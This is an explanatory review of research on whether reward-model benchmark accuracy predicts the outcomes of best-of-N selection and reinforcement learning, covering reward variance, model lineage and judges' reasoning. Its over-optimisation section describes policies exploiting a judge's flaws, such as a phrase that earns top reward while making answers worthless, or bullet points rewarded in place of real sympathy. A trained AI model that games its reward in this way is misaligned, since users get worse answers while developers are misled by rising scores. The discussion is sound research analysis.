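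Of the 17 reward models, the three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection. Yet the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than before training. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training seems to be enough to cause these poor results. Two reward models built from Tulu but trained only on Skywork's data produced somewhat better policies, which scored 57.0 and 58.5.

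Among the 14 reward models that scored about 50 or more on RewardBench 2, the correlation between that score and the final result is 0.66 for best-of-16 selection and −0.72 for reinforcement learning. The negative correlation mostly reflects which reward models the researchers chose to test, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. But a developer who picked the highest scorer would have gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning.

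The evidence on model lineage comes from a single policy. A stronger test would also train a Llama policy with reward models from both series. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any decline later in the run.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

A perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible selector for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because it makes responses that score above the policy's average more likely, and the increase is larger the further above average they score.

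Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models give these scores:

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward model B | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

Both rank every pair correctly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. If *p* is the probability of a good answer, and the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of a good answer, each training step changes that number by

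step size × p(1 − p) × (good score − mediocre score).

With a step size of 1, the first step is 0.25 for reward model A and 0.025 for reward model B. The policy goes from 50% to 90% good answers in 13 steps with A and about 130 with B.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this using reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses the policy actually writes. In the example, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared gap, or 0.25 for A and 0.0025 for B. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

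variance^(−1/3).

A hundredfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum by a factor of about 4.6. The slowdown in the example is about tenfold, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets only a minimum. High variance doesn't guarantee useful training, since a reward model can give responses widely different scores and still rank them in the wrong order.

Which reward model is better also depends on the policy. If a policy writes mediocre answers half the time and gibberish the other half, B separates the two by 1.9 and A by only 1, so B now trains it faster. This may partly explain why reward models from another lineage did badly in the Tulu experiment, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

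In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Five of their reward models correctly ranked 59–66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31–0.63 for the others. Pythia improved more slowly with this reward model than with the less accurate ones.

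Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six is a very small sample, and the researchers designed one of the models to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is partly built in. The experiment still confirms that accuracy alone can mislead.

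### Earlier tests against full training runs

In 2024, Frick and colleagues checked PPE scores against the results of training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the response it scored highest on each prompt with a lower-ranked one, and used direct preference optimization to train a copy of Llama on these pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 votes.

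Five of the copies ended up above the original model and four slightly below it. The 44-point gap between the best and worst copies means visitors would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Accuracy on PPE's human-preference half predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77, whereas RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, which suggests that weak spots matter.

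With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. That correlation is also the best result from many measures, and the accuracy labels came from the same website as the final votes. The training method also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because direct preference optimization uses only which response in a pair is better. A reward model with tiny gaps between its scores would have done no worse.

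Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both selection and reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each reward model in turn served as the standard of true quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement each substitute achieved:

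(J_substitute − J_start) / (J_standard − J_start),

where J is a policy's average score under the standard. If the policy starts at 2, reaches 4 when trained on the standard itself and reaches 3 when trained on a substitute, the result is ½.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent. Randomly reversing labels may also poorly imitate the systematic errors of real judges.

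These correlations depended on the test pairs. Accuracy best predicted the results of best-of-N selection when the pairs contrasted middling responses with poor ones, whereas for PPO it was more predictive when they contrasted very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-quality responses, so the judge's errors on those responses matter more.

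Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested reward models with MRMBench instead of pairs. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of each response to predict human ratings of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. No reward model ranked near the top on all six. On the harder version of the test, for example, RM-Gemma-2B scored 71.7% for helpfulness and 45.5% for harmlessness.

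The researchers then trained a policy with each of ten reward models. For every quality, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. However, the ten reward models came from two starting models and five amounts of training data, so almost any measure that improves with more data would have correlated with the results, perhaps including ordinary accuracy. The classifier also measures what information a reward model contains, which may differ from how the model uses it. For example, a reward model could represent verbosity perfectly and still reward too much of it.

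During training, Huo and colleagues skipped responses whose representations were far from all the groups they had identified for the six qualities, because they assumed the reward was less reliable for those responses. This raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%.

### Replications from 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes a larger test that used each of 13 reward models to train four small language models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in quality was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Another reward model measured quality, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the results.

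They argue that some ranking errors do no harm and others even help. In a simplified model of training, the push on a response is

probability of writing it × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the average reward is 0. An excellent response with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.01, while a mediocre one with a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 20% gets 0.1. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can stay there for a long time. A less accurate reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a very low score would prevent this.

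The researchers used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward, because training would usually make those responses less likely anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

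Ma and colleagues also found weak links for judges of personal preferences. The rank correlation between scores on their benchmark and later results was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO, and it was lower still for the two other personalised benchmarks they tested. The published values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, so they are too imprecise to contradict the strong best-of-16 result from RewardBench 2.

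### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. Selection and training both favour responses that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. A fixed set of test pairs may contain very few responses that the judge overrates.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that gets the top score but makes the response worthless. About 0.2% of random pairs would include such a response, so the flaw would barely affect the judge's accuracy. Best-of-16 selection would choose a response with the phrase 1.6% of the time, and selection from 1,000 candidates would choose one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning could do more damage, because each high reward for the phrase makes the policy more likely to use it again. Eventually most responses might contain it, and the judge's original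 accuracy would no longer describe how well it judges them.

Frick and colleagues saw a mild version of this in best-of-N selection, where many reward models picked worse answers on one coding test when they had more candidates. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, true quality levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when the policy trained on an imperfect reward model. The policy usually changed less to reach a given quality when the reward model was more accurate, so accuracy probably matters more in long training runs than the results after one pass suggest.

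*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and the specialised RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in the same way with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's results on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and compare the judges' reasons with them. On HelpSteer3 pairs, it found flawed reasons behind 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts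 and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across all seven judges, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of verdicts that were correct for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B's collapse. Without it, the published scores for the other six judges give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. With so few judges, it is hard to say how much better the stricter measure predicts training results.

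A training experiment also supports checking a judge's reasons. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share with flawed reasons fell to 29.2%. Policies trained with the first judge averaged 59.4 on other tests and those trained with the second averaged 61.7, up from 53.9 before training.

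### What a benchmark score can justify

Accuracy is most useful for choosing a selector. Developers should compare candidates by their scores on the relevant subject where they can, and then test the leading ones on samples from the model they plan to use. That test would also show whether the samples vary enough for selection to be worthwhile.

When developers choose a reward model for training, accuracy can rule out bad ones but can't reliably rank good ones. In the Tulu experiment, the three reward models that scored 42 or less on RewardBench 2 all produced worse policies than the nine good ones from the same series. Above that level, Malik and colleagues recommend using the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the finished reward model. Before training the policy, developers can also measure how widely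 the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses. To detect over-optimisation, they need to check the policy during training using a measure other than the reward.

A benchmark score describes a model's judging ability only on the kinds of pairs and labels in that benchmark. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro judged 92.0% of RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro (90.1%). But on PPE's human-preference pairs it scored 62.7%, below both Gemini 2.5 Pro (69.8%) and the much smaller Qwen3-14B (65.2%). A disappointing training run isn't good evidence that a model judges poorly. In the Tulu experiment, the reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at selecting responses but among the worst sources of reward for training.
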